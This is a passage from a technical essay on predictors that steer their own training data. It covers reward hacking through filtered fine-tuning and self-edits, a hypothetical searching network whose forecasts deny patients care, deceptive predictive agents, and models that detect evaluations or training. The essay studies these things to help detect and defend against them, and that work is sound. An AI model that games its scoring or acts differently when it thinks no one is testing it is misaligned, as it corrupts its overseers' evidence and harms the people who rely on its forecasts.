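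Live tests of recommendation algorithms face a related problem but often have the opposite aim. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) studies trials where two algorithms serve different users but learn from shared data, so each benefits from data the other gathered. One remedy is to train each algorithm only on data from its own users, though having less data can harm one more than the other. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) instead weights the shared records by how likely each was to come from one algorithm or the other.

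Brennan and colleagues want the test to include an algorithm's effect on its own future data. This makes sense for a company that plans to deploy the whole system, but a builder who wants an honest predictor needs to exclude that effect. Training predictors on separate data can be acceptable in a laboratory, but they still need to be evaluated on the same test.

That test must contain enough difficult experiments. When both are scored on the same data, a predictor that reports 0.1 for B will usually lose to an honest one after about a dozen runs of B. A report of 0.4 is much harder to detect, and the laboratory would need about 270 runs of B for the honest predictor to win 95% of the time. Reusing one fixed set for many comparisons also lets developers select models that happen to suit it, so a long project periodically needs fresh random experiments.

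### How strong the selection is

Comparing a few models usually exerts only weak pressure, and its strength can be estimated. Suppose each predictor has learned B's success rate from its own hundred runs. Their reports will then scatter around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05. If a manager keeps the predictor with the lowest total loss in its own loop, the average surviving report depends on how many predictors compete and how precisely the manager knows their losses.

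| Predictors compared | Average surviving report if losses are known exactly | Average surviving report if each loss comes from 200 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.472 | 0.480 |
| 5 | 0.442 | 0.459 |
| 10 | 0.423 | 0.446 |
| 100 | 0.375 | 0.412 |
| 1,000 | 0.338 | 0.386 |

These figures assume that the total loss is linear near 0.5 and that the scatter is normally distributed. Choosing among ten predictors lowers the report by about one standard deviation, so the laboratory runs B about 45% of the time instead of 50%. If engineers then retrain the selected predictor on many results from B, its report returns to 0.5.

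A training setting can have a more lasting effect because it shapes every later version. Suppose one setting consistently yields a report of 0.4 and another yields 0.5. If each runs in its own loop, the biased setting has the lower average loss about 80% of the time after 100 experiments and about 97% of the time after 500, so more data makes the wrong choice more likely. If the project keeps the biased setting, retraining won't correct the forecast.

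Selection among a few models is much less likely than selection among many to find an elaborate strategy for steering the laboratory, because training must first produce a model that has one. If one training run in a thousand produces such a model, a project that trains thirty models has at most a 3% chance of producing one. A population of 1,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least one at the start. If that model always ranked near the top, the copying rule of Krueger and colleagues could spread it through the whole population in about a dozen rounds. An automated search over hundreds of live settings therefore needs a common test more urgently than an annual choice between two model lines.

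## Training signals that pass through the choice of data

An outer loop restores the data term by choosing among trained predictors. Some training methods instead put that term directly into the updates of a single predictor, so it acts at every step and doesn't require a suitable candidate to arise by chance. Several of these methods are standard for training language models, and a builder might adopt one without thinking about experiments.

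### Reinforcement learning on the experiments that run

The data term is Σ ℓ_a (ds_a/dθ). To compute it directly, engineers would need the expected loss on every experiment, including those the laboratory skipped. An identity from calculus gets round this. For any positive probability s, the derivative ds/dθ equals s times d(ln s)/dθ, so

Σ ℓ_a (ds_a/dθ) = Σ s_a ℓ_a (d ln s_a/dθ).

The right-hand side is an average over the experiments that are run, so each run's recorded loss, multiplied by the derivative of the log-probability of choosing that experiment, gives an estimate of the data term. Statisticians call that derivative the score, so this estimate is known as the score-function gradient. The REINFORCE algorithm uses it.

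In the A/B loop at q = 0.5, the derivative is 1/q = 2 for a run of B and −1/(1 − q) = −2 for a run of A. Runs of B contribute 1.386 on average and runs of A contribute −0.112. Both kinds of run are equally common, so the average is 0.637, which is the data term that ordinary training omits. Single runs are noisy, but after about thirty runs the estimated full derivative would typically be two standard errors above zero.

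Engineers can train a language model on the effects of its forecasts on data selection without a formula for the selector, which could be a person whose reasoning nobody can write down. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) compares two gradients. Supervised fine-tuning, which fits a model to given responses, averages −∇ log π(y*|x) over a fixed dataset, where π(y*|x) is the probability that the model assigns to response y* for query x. Reinforcement learning averages r(x, y) ∇ log π(y|x) over responses y that the model itself produced, where r is the reward. If y is a written forecast and r is the negative loss on whichever experiment the selector then runs, the reward already includes the forecast's effect on the choice of experiment.

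Suppose such a model sometimes writes 0.4 for B and sometimes 0.6. The two forecasts are equally inaccurate, with an expected loss of 0.714 when B runs. But the average loss is 0.319 after a forecast of 0.4 and 0.451 after 0.6, because the lower forecast makes A more likely to run. Reinforcement learning would therefore favour 0.4. If engineers instead graded the forecasts on a fixed set of runs of B, 0.4 and 0.6 would earn equal rewards and 0.5 would earn the most. Reinforcement learning is therefore safe here as long as the forecasts don't affect which runs are used for grading.

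Over several rounds, a choice can also earn credit for what comes after it. Suppose the predictor's parameters stay fixed for T rounds while it reads a growing record. The probability of the whole history is the product of the selector's choice probabilities, s_1 to s_T, and nature's probabilities for the results. Nature's factors don't depend on θ when forecasts affect only selection, so they vanish when we differentiate the logarithm. The data term is then the average of

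Σ_t (d ln s_t/dθ) (ℓ_t + ℓ_{t+1} + … + ℓ_T).

Setting the discount factor to zero, as in the prisoner's dilemma test, removes the credit for later losses. This would help in a laboratory that used May's forecasts to choose June's experiments, provided that May's reward covered only experiments chosen before those forecasts were made. In the A/B loop, the selector acts after the forecast is made but before it is scored, so a zero discount factor would not help.

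A builder can check for the data term by adding 1 to the recorded loss of every run of B and recomputing the update from the same records. Adding a constant doesn't change the loss's derivative, so ordinary retraining gives the same update, but the score-function estimate rises from 0.637 to 1.637 on average. With sampled forecasts, the builder should average over many samples, because the constant can shift the result from a small batch by chance. The check doesn't require guessing what a steering strategy would look like.

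### A selector inside the predictor

Some systems train the predictor and the selector as one network. *ALINE* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) closely matches the loop in this respect, although it is not a language model. It uses a single transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with two output heads. One head makes probabilistic predictions and the other chooses the next data point to query. Training adds the prediction loss to a policy-gradient loss for the choices, and both losses adjust the shared layers.

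After each query, the selecting head receives the reward

R_t = average of [ln q(y*|x*, D_t) − ln q(y*|x*, D_{t−1})].

Here D_t is the data collected after t queries, and the x* are target questions with true answers y*. The reward is the improvement in the network's own predictions on those targets. Huang and colleagues first trained the predicting head on randomly chosen queries, because its early predictions would have been a poor guide for choosing queries, then trained both heads together. On a test of locating hidden sources, ALINE gained at least 8.91 units of information, compared with 7.70 for the best alternative method and 5.17 for random queries. On an economic model, it scored 14.37, slightly below the best alternative's 14.60.

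The shared layers do receive a signal about the data that the network's choices brought in. But the targets come from a distribution fixed in advance, so an easy query earns no reward unless it improves predictions elsewhere. Adding a constant to the loss on queried points leaves the update unchanged, because neither loss function includes predictions on those points. ALINE's simulator supplies the answers to the targets, whereas a laboratory would have to run the target experiments too. If the laboratory saved money by scoring the network on the experiments the network had just chosen, the reward would favour A, and the data term would affect the shared layers that produce the forecasts.

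Easy queries are sometimes the right choice. In a simulated perception test, ALINE was used to estimate how often an observer guesses or makes a careless slip. It selected stimuli so extreme that an attentive observer would almost never get them wrong, because a mistake on such a stimulus suggests inattention. A trend toward predictable experiments is therefore weak evidence of steering until someone checks what the experiments were meant to measure.

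A predictor and the part that selects its data may not need to be trained jointly to perform well. In *Efficient Adaptive Data Acquisition via Pretrained Belief Representations*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a data-selecting head on the internal representations of an already trained predictor. They report better results than leading methods of this type, with far fewer training samples. If a builder also freezes the predictor while training the head, no training signal about the choice of data can reach the forecasts.

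The training signal can pass through smooth weights as well as shared parameters, if a programmer uses such weights in place of a hard choice between experiments. Hudson deliberately let the gradient pass through the weights in simulation, but this can also happen by accident on a fixed file. Suppose a file contains equal numbers of runs of A and B, and an engineer weights each record by some measure of the predictor's confidence, which is q for B and 1 − q for A. The average weighted loss is then half the total loss of the loop, and gradient descent lowers q to zero although the file never changes. If the engineer treats the weights as constants during differentiation, q stays at 0.5. The engineer can distinguish the two versions by adding 1 to B's losses, which changes the update only when the gradient passes through the weights.

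### Imitating outputs that passed a filter

Engineers often improve a language model by sampling many responses, keeping the good ones and fine-tuning on those. This is a form of reinforcement learning, though it looks like ordinary imitation. Let the reward r be 1 for a response that passes the filter and 0 for one that fails. Since rejected responses contribute zero, the gradient for imitating the kept ones is proportional to the sum of r ∇ log π(y|x) over all the samples, which is the reinforcement-learning gradient for r.

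The match is exact only while the samples come from the current model. If training continues until the model reproduces the kept samples, each response's new probability is its old one multiplied by its chance of passing, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) calls this reward-weighted supervised fine-tuning and lists the well-known methods STaR, ReST and ReST-EM as examples.

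In the A/B loop, suppose a language model writes 0.1 for B half the time and 0.5 otherwise. The laboratory acts on each forecast, and engineers keep only the forecasts with a loss below 0.1. Neither forecast can achieve that when the laboratory runs B, so a forecast is kept only when the laboratory runs A and A succeeds. That happens 89% of the time after a forecast of 0.1 and about 50% of the time after 0.5. If the model is trained to fully imitate the kept forecasts, the share of 0.1 forecasts rises to 64% after one round and 95% after five, even though the engineers never use a reinforcement-learning algorithm.

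To test for this, engineers can regrade the same forecasts on experiments chosen by coin toss. Both forecasts then pass equally often, and the share stays at 50%. However, a pass mark can do harm even on fixed questions, because it is not a proper scoring rule. If engineers graded only runs of B and kept only forecasts with losses below 0.5, a forecast of 0.1 would pass half the time and the honest forecast would never pass.

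Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out where repeated filtering leads. They had image generators in mind. A user requests a picture, receives several and enlarges a favourite, and the favourites later enter a training set. In their model, a user picks one of K samples with probability proportional to e^r, where r measures how much the user likes the image. As K grows, the next model's distribution approaches

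p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) e^{r(x)} / (average of e^r under p_t).

If half the images have a reward one point higher than the rest, the share of higher-reward images rises to 62% in one round when users choose between two images, and to 73% when they choose among very many. The average of e^r, where r is the reward, rises each round by an amount at least proportional to the variance of e^r, until only outputs with the highest reward remain.

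In the limit of large K, t rounds of this imitation produce the same distribution as reinforcement learning from human feedback with β = 1/t. That method maximizes a reward fitted to people's preferences, minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. Ten rounds of imitation therefore have the same effect as explicitly optimizing the reward with β = 0.1, and each further round weakens the penalty for diverging from the original model.

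Ferbach and colleagues retrained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the picture showed an aeroplane, the output collapsed to aeroplanes within ten rounds. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in any class, the class proportions still became steadily more unequal, because the classifier gives higher confidence to some classes than others. The confidence reward is more worrying for a laboratory, because a filter that keeps confident forecasts would favour experiment A over B even though it seems neutral between them.

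In a run where filtered output made up a third of the training mixture, adding real photographs kept the classes roughly equal while the average reward rose and then levelled off. Ferbach and colleagues also prove a limit on how far such a mixture can drift from its reference data, but it applies only if the filtered share is less than 1/K. Real data may not help enough against malicious curators. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), a limited amount of it failed to protect a CIFAR-10 model from them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets users' tastes change along with the model, which adds preference drift to the risk of lost diversity. A selector that engineers retrain on the predictor's outputs could drift in the same way.

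A laboratory predictor has an advantage over an image generator because the results it trains on come from real experiments. The probability of a record is s(e) p(y|e), where s(e) is the chance that the selector picks experiment e and p(y|e) is the chance that e gives result y. The second factor doesn't depend on the predictor's parameters, so retraining on the results still pulls the forecast for B back to 0.5. An image generator trained to imitate its own filtered images lacks this correction, because each round starts from the model's own distribution.

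The protection fails if somebody filters the results after seeing them. If the forecast probability that B succeeds is 0.6 and an engineer deletes the failures, presuming they are errors, retraining raises the forecast to 1. The protection also partly fails when a language model proposes the experiments and engineers train it on the entire record, including its own proposals. Suppose the selector accepts every proposal for A but only half of those for B. If the model fully imitates the record, its odds of proposing B halve each round, and B's share of proposals falls from 50% to 33%, 20% and then 11%. Forecasts of the results can stay unbiased while this happens. Engineers can find this fault by checking whether the training loss covers the description of the experiment or only its result.

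### Rewards for useful training data

Some recent language models learn to write their own training data. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called SEAL, which has two nested loops. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", such as a list of the passage's implications. In the inner loop, a copy of the model trains on the self-edit and then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The copy's accuracy determines the reward. The outer loop keeps the self-edits that helped and trains the model to imitate them.

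SEAL's objective depends on the model's parameters in two ways, because they determine both which self-edits the model writes and how well it does after training on them. Zweiger and colleagues can't differentiate the reward, so they treat it as fixed and keep only r ∇ log p(self-edit). SEAL's outer loop therefore keeps the gradient through the choice of data and omits the gradient through the forecast, the opposite of ordinary retraining. A stop-gradient in the code doesn't prove that training hides the incentive, since that depends on which quantity is held constant.

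The main experiment used a model with seven billion parameters and SQuAD, a collection of passages with questions. The outer loop ran for two rounds of 50 passages each.

| Training data | Accuracy after one passage | Accuracy after 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage itself | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and implications by the untrained model | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and implications by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
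| Passage and implications by SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

In a second experiment, a smaller model chose data transformations and training settings for visual puzzles. Its self-edits led to correct answers 72.5% of the time, up from 20% before the outer loop. The test used eight puzzles, which the researchers had selected because the model could solve them with the right settings, so the SQuAD result is better evidence that a model can learn to choose data for its effect on its own later performance.

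Training can therefore give a model this incentive in practice, but what the model learns depends on who writes the questions used to score it. SEAL's questions came with the passages, so the model couldn't raise its reward by making them easier. Zweiger and colleagues note that needing ready-made questions limits the method, and suggest that the model could write its own. That would scale better, but a model that writes both its training data and the questions can earn rewards with easy questions. Similarly, in the A/B laboratory, a predictor rewarded for lowering its average loss on the next month's experiments could cut that loss from 0.375 to 0.120 by getting B run one time in ten instead of half the time.

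A builder can test for this by scoring the updated copies on a separate exam that the model had no part in choosing. If self-edits that earned high rewards do no better there, the model has probably learned to influence its exam. Even when the exam is fixed in advance, the reward doesn't measure anything outside it. SEAL's accuracy on earlier passages gradually fell as it made further edits.

*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) gives the model more control over its own training than SEAL does. The model proposes five self-edit templates per round, and each template yields three self-edits for each of 50 passages. The reward is 1 if a self-edit improves the current model's accuracy and 0 otherwise. The test questions still come from SQuAD, so the model has no control over them.

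### Later losses and earlier computation

Language models read and predict text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. While processing one token, the model stores internal results that it can use for later tokens. Training therefore sends a signal from the losses on later tokens back to the computation at earlier ones, which might look like an incentive to influence the future.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write the gradient as if each position had its own copy of the parameters, θ_i. With ℓ_j as the loss at position j, it is

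Σ_i Σ_{j≥i} ∂ℓ_j/∂θ_i.

The terms with j > i reward computation at position i that helps with a later prediction, which Wu and colleagues call pre-caching. A model might also help its later predictions by accident, because what it computes for the current prediction is useful again later. They call this breadcrumbs. To separate the two, they trained "myopic" models without the j > i terms.

In one version of an artificial task that required sums of earlier calculations, the ordinary model had a loss of 0.003 and the myopic model had a loss of 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. The gap was much smaller on natural text. A small GPT-2 model reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a model that could see only the current token reached 5.33, so most of the benefit of context evidently came from breadcrumbs. In tests on the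 Pythia models, the gap generally grew with size, up to the largest model tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) also finds that planning depends on the task. The models' internal plans covered mainly the next few tokens on one task, but reached much further ahead on a task that required longer plans.

This kind of training gives a prediction no credit for changing what comes next, because the next token comes from the recorded text whatever the model predicted. Suppose a laboratory puts a year of forecasts, experiments and results into one long sequence. The loss on December's results can train the model to work out in January how quickly a reagent is ageing, but not to issue a January forecast that makes December's experiments easier, because those experiments are already in the sequence. Adding a constant to December's losses leaves the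 update unchanged.

Other training steps can credit forecasts for their effect on which data is selected. If engineers keep only the years with a low average loss and train the model to reproduce the forecasts from those years, the model is imitating filtered outputs. If the model generates forecasts in a live laboratory and receives a reward based on the year's total loss, the score-function gradient applies. The ability to compute ahead could then make a learned steering strategy more effective, but the incentive to steer would come from the filter or the reward.

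The table lists the incentive that each feature transmits when the predictor's outputs influence the choice of data.

| Feature of the pipeline | Incentive transmitted | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting recorded results, with fixed weights | Accurate forecasts only | Adding a constant to B's losses leaves the update unchanged |
| Reinforcement learning on fixed questions with a proper score | Accurate forecasts only | The constant has no effect on average |
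| Reinforcement learning on experiments chosen after the forecast | Steering toward easy experiments | The constant changes the average update |
| Credit for losses in later rounds | Steering later choices too, sometimes toward informative experiments | Find how many later losses enter each reward |
| Shared predictor and selector, rewarded on preset targets | Choosing informative data | Confirm that the network can't influence the targets |
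| Shared predictor and selector, rewarded on the chosen data | Choosing easy data | The constant changes the update |
| Record weights that depend on forecasts | Giving hard records less weight | See whether the gradient passes through the weights |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own filtered forecasts | Whatever helps a forecast pass, including steering | Regrade the forecasts on randomly chosen experiments |
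| Training on the model's own accepted proposals | Proposing what the selector accepts | See whether the loss covers the proposal |
| Reward for data that improve the model on a fixed exam | Choosing data that help with that exam | Measure performance outside the exam |
| The same reward, with an exam the model influences | Making the exam easier | Score the updated model on an independent exam |
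| Long sequences of recorded data | Preparing internally for later predictions | Compare with myopic training |

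## Whether a predictor could steer its data without being trained to

Training on recorded results rewards only accurate forecasts, but a network can produce them in more than one way. Suppose one network estimates B's chance of success and reports that estimate. A second network makes the same estimate, then calculates the expected loss of every possible report and outputs the one with the lowest. On past records, both networks report 0.5, because B has already run and no report can change that, so the honest report has the lowest expected loss. Once the laboratory acts on the forecasts, the first network still reports 0.5, but the second reports zero if it has learned how the selector responds.

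The second network learned to look for low loss, though no update taught it to steer. Looking for low loss led to honest reports only while those reports had no consequences. A training method can therefore hide an incentive that the trained predictor still acts on.

### Four routes to steering

Hudson lists four ways in which a predictor might come to act on its influence, even if no training gradient passes through the effects of its forecasts:

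- The model searches over possible forecasts and picks the one with the best expected score. Engineers may have built the search in, or it may have developed during training.
- Selection pressures other than gradient descent favour steering. Hudson's examples are population-based training and economic competition.
- A model trained only on historical data generalizes to a setting where it can influence the outcome.
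- Developers build powerful models by some process that doesn't use gradients.

Economic competition is the least obvious of these. If laboratories buy whichever predictor has had the lowest loss in other customers' loops, the market acts as an outer loop, even though no company set one up.

Search or generalization could still lead a predictor to steer its data after a laboratory has removed every outer loop and every reward for steering. People disagree about how likely this is. In the 2019 argument over Predict-O-Matic, Lukas Finnveden granted that a model would probably not seek self-fulfilling forecasts if engineers trained it only on data it couldn't affect and then froze it. Yet the list includes Hudson's historical-data case, which is almost the same. An earlier version of Hudson's paper specifies that the model "knows it can influence the outcome". That is a substantial extra condition,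 since a network with no information about its influence can't exploit it.

Hudson's hospital example shows how much harm a predictor could do with one forecast if it searched for the best score. Suppose now that the hospital gives extra care only to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. No forecast can be correct for patients whose risk is 90% without the care and 20% with it, because they get the care if the forecast is 90% and don't if it is 20%. Gradient descent would move the forecast back and forth across the threshold, so some of these patients would get the care. A predictor that searched for the best score would report exactly 70%, the highest forecast that doesn't trigger the care, and all of these patients would face the 90% risk. The expected log loss of that forecast would be 0.441, compared with more than 1.03 for any forecast that triggered the care.

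### What past records leave open

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) write that a trained language model could internally be a loose collection of heuristics, a predictive model of the world, an agent that minimizes its own loss, an agent that maximizes long-run predictive accuracy, or a deceptive agent that wants power. Any of these might predict the training text well, but they could behave very differently elsewhere. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that "there is nothing we can safely do with" a model if all we know about it is that it learned to predict.

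Hubinger and colleagues want a purely predictive model, which they define as myopic. It gives the best prediction it can each time and never accepts a worse one now to make later ones easier. This definition rules out steering toward easy experiments, but it describes the goal of training and is not evidence that training achieves it.

They are fairly optimistic that it can. They regard prediction as the easiest case they know of for inner alignment, the problem of getting a model that really has the intended aim, because the objective is so simple. They also think pre-training is relatively unlikely to produce deceptive agents, and hope methods for inspecting networks can deal with the remaining risk.

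The two networks in the A/B loop give this optimism some support. The searching network still has to estimate B's chance of success, and the extra work it does to search never lowers its loss on the records. If training favours simpler networks, it should favour the one that doesn't search. But that advantage is smaller in a large model that already compares options for other purposes and can reuse the same machinery.

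How a model represents the source of its data also matters. Hubinger and colleagues compare the process that collects training data to a camera pointed at the world, and note that a model can't determine with certainty when the camera stopped recording. For example, developers might pre-train a model on data from 2021 and then fine-tune it on data from 2022. In a laboratory that retrains its model every month, the camera never stops, and an experiment the model forecasts today may appear in next month's training data.

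Hubinger and colleagues also suggest training on data in time order, so that the model has already practised forecasting the near future. Laboratory records arrive in that order, which brings training closer to use. Training still differs from use in that the selector had already made its choice in every training record.

### Predictors that model themselves

A predictor needs some representation of its own influence to steer its data deliberately. evhub argued that a predictor would come to identify with its model of itself, and John_Maxwell had two further replies. The first was that a predictor would have to learn about itself by observation, as neuroscientists learn about their own brains. The second was that it might notice that two things are alike without concluding that they are the same thing, just as a person can expect all staplers to work alike without thinking there is only one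 stapler.

evhub thought the brain was the wrong comparison, since people have good models of themselves without knowing any neuroscience. Abram Demski expected partial self-knowledge, and thought a predictor might have good guesses about what it was about to predict. If it also anticipated how people would respond, it could "jump ahead" to a self-fulfilling forecast that would otherwise have emerged over many rounds of use.

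Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, describe a dilemma in which an estimator risks systematic error if it ignores the effects of its own forecasts, but if it accounts for them, it may have an incentive to choose outputs that make its estimates come true.

The dilemma is milder when forecasts affect only which experiment runs. B succeeds half the time however often the laboratory runs it, so a model of the selector doesn't make the forecast for B any more accurate. But when the technician takes extra care after a favourable forecast, an accurate predictor has to allow for its own effect. It could misuse that knowledge to give the best-scoring report instead of the honest one, but this would lower its expected loss by only about 0.0001, compared with 0.319 for misusing a model of the selector in the A/B loop.

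Training therefore rewards a predictor for knowing about its own influence mainly where it has little to gain from exploiting that knowledge. The danger is that the predictor learns about its influence from cases like the technician's and then applies that knowledge to the selector. A laboratory makes this easier if it feeds the predictor its own past forecasts and people's responses to them.

### The argument that coordinated errors are rare

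Researchers at LawZero think a steering predictor is very unlikely to arise by accident. Fornasiere and colleagues note that training begins with a random network, which has no coherent goals, and moves toward an ideal estimator, which has none either, though the network could still acquire goals on the way. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) uses the game of Go to illustrate how unlikely that is. If one move in a hundred is good and a player must find about a hundred of them, random play succeeds with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰.

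Bengio and colleagues develop this into a bound. Designers specify a harmful event, and a guardrail withholds any forecast whose release would, by the predictor's own estimate, raise the odds of that event too much. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would still raise the odds by more than a set limit, compared with releasing no forecasts. They argue that a dangerous predictor would have to give many false assurances of safety that are all consistent with one another.

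They sort predictors into loss bands, groups with nearly the same training loss. At every step of training,

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any loss band at initialization. C_bad limits how much training can multiply the dangerous share within a band. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band at initialization, and training raises that share at most a thousandfold, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

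In the proof, the dangerous share within each band after training is at most C_bad times the initial share, which is at most R_shell. Averaging over the bands gives the bound. The strength of the bound therefore depends on how large these two factors are. For example, suppose one predictor in a billion were dangerous in each band at the start, and every trained predictor were dangerous. A C_bad of one billion would still satisfy the theorem, but the bound would be 1.

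| Part of the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| The bound holds, given C_bad | Proved |
| The ideal Bayesian forecaster is consequence-invariant | Proved, relative to its prior |
| R_shell is small | Argued from geometry, not established for any specific harm |
| C_bad is small | Argued from the absence of a training signal about consequences |
| The ideal forecaster is safe enough behind the guardrail | Assumed, to be checked for each use |
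| Nobody has engineered the prior or the data to cause harm | Assumed |

Suppose a predictor answers 10,000 questions, and a harmful plan needs at least half of the predictor's squared error to fall on a particular 100 of them. If the vector of errors is equally likely to point in any direction, those 100 questions receive 1% of the squared error on average. According to a formula in the paper's appendix, the chance that they receive half or more is below 10⁻³⁵⁰⁰.

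Bengio and colleagues give another example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 conversational turns with each of 100 users. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given error and the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 errors is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this figure only to convey the scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

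Errors in a neural network are far from independent, because all its answers come from the same parameters. If one predictor in a hundred generally underestimated emotional dependence, that predictor might make all 10,000 errors, so the dangerous share of predictors would be one in a hundred. Likewise, the searching network needs only one rule to distort every forecast. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that their sparsity estimate weakens if the harmful errors lie along directions in which predictors can vary widely without changing their loss.

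They also consider an inner search like this one. They reply that its harmful outputs would still have to form a structured pattern of errors, and that such patterns are rare at a given loss, whatever produces them. This argument works better for their design than for an ordinary laboratory's. Their training objective reaches zero only if the predictor matches the ideal forecaster on every question, including hypothetical ones about the effects of its own outputs. A laboratory's loss on recorded results covers far fewer questions, and the searching network answers all of them honestly, so it has the same loss as the honest network and belongs to the same band.

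### When one forecast is enough

Bengio and colleagues limit their argument to harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause. They also exclude honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power. Their argument therefore doesn't cover much of what can go wrong in a laboratory loop.

Suppose again that the laboratory has run B ten times and the predictor reports the share of successes. About 1% of the time it will report 0.1 or less by chance, and the selector will then run B at most one time in ten. Predictors that suppress one experiment are therefore common. But with a thousand experiments like B and independent errors, the chance of suppressing at least a hundred of them is below 10⁻⁵⁹. The rarity argument is therefore strong against accidental distortion on that scale, provided the errors have no common cause, but it does not show that any single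 experiment is safe from suppression.

Suppose a laboratory tests a compound for toxicity only when the predicted chance of toxicity is above 5%. If the predictor mistakenly forecasts 4%, the laboratory skips the test and gets no result that could correct the error. A guardrail could query the predictor about whether releasing the forecast makes the laboratory more likely to miss a toxic compound. A predictor that was steering its data would then have to give a second false answer. But if the guardrail withheld the forecast, the laboratory might not run the test either. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding a forecast is the cautious choice, and say that cases where withholding is itself risky need separate analysis.

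Even a little steering toward easy experiments also reduces loss. A predictor that suppresses ten hard experiments out of a thousand gets about 1% of the available reduction. By contrast, Bengio and colleagues say that escape from human oversight, one of the harms they discuss, would take many coordinated false judgements.

The risk also depends on where training starts. The Scientist AI predictor does not start from a pre-trained language model, but a laboratory may well fine-tune one. Such a model has learned from text by people pursuing goals, and Fornasiere and colleagues note that it often imitates an agent when someone samples text from it. Repeated retraining adds to the risk. If each fresh run has at most a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous predictor, a hundred runs have up to a one-in-ten-thousand chance of producing at least one.

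The rarity claim is easier to refute than to confirm. Bengio and colleagues propose searching narrow loss bands for dangerous predictors. Finding many would show that R_shell is not small, but finding none would be only weak evidence that it is. Random networks are almost never accurate, so researchers would need special sampling methods to study the low-loss bands where trained predictors end up.

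### Evidence that models recognize tests and training

A predictor that behaves well on past records and steers in live use must respond to some difference between the two. Recent research has mostly studied a related ability, that of language models to tell an evaluation from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts on which the best of nine leading models scored 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best score on transcripts of models acting as agents was 0.95. But *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) discusses an experiment by Needham and colleagues in which even the best model did worse than a simple human baseline.

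Whether a model mentions being tested is a poor guide to whether it can detect a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Spontaneous mentions of being evaluated fell from 11.0% to 2.3% between the two models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested six models with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity. In every model, a probe could separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts, with scores above 0.7.

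Recognising a test can also change a model's behaviour. When Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) strengthened or weakened models' awareness of being tested, the models' safety-related behaviour changed, though the size and direction of the change varied between models.

There is less evidence that models recognize training than that they recognize testing. Bengio and colleagues mention it only as a possibility, citing a 2026 paper by Fornasiere and others that reports that language models recognize dropout and random noise applied to their internal activity. Engineers commonly use dropout during training and switch it off afterwards, so a model that noticed it would have a clue that it was being trained.

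All these results concern language models, and the figures for named models come from Claude, which Anthropic trains to act as an assistant as well as to predict text. They are only indirect evidence about a network trained purely to forecast experiments, whose training data would include little or nothing about how people test AI. But such a network might not need that knowledge. If its inputs include dates, any experiment dated later than its training records is probably live. *EvalDetectBench* measures whether models can detect an evaluation, not whether they tend to act on that information. Detection may be very easy for a laboratory predictor, so the risk depends mainly on that tendency.

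## How selective data biases what the predictor learns

If a forecast for B is too low by chance, the laboratory rarely runs the experiment that would correct it, so the error can look like steering. How long the error lasts depends on how the predictor learns.

In the A/B loop, suppose the predictor stores its forecast for B as a logit, z = ln(q/(1 − q)), and gradient descent adjusts z after every experiment. When B runs, the derivative of the log loss with respect to z is q − y, where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. When A runs, z stays the same. B runs with probability q and succeeds half the time, so the expected change in z per round is

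η q(0.5 − q),

where η is the learning rate. This is positive whenever q is between 0 and 0.5, so on average training always raises a forecast that is too low. But it may do so very slowly. At q = 0.01 the expected change is 0.0049η, compared with 0.49η if the laboratory ran B every time, so the forecast recovers 100 times more slowly.

The table shows roughly how many rounds the forecast takes to rise to 0.25 at a learning rate of 0.1, if it follows the expected change exactly.

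| Starting forecast for B | B always runs | B runs with probability q | B's selection probability never falls below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33 | 209 | 209 |
| 0.01 | 86 | 2,160 | 1,150 |
| 0.001 | 132 | 20,300 | 2,090 |

A forecast that is too high recovers much faster because it makes the laboratory run B more often. It takes only about 95 rounds to fall from 0.99 to 0.75.

The average loss is lower at q = 0.01 than at q = 0.5, so it rises as training corrects the forecast. Monitoring it would therefore not reveal the error.

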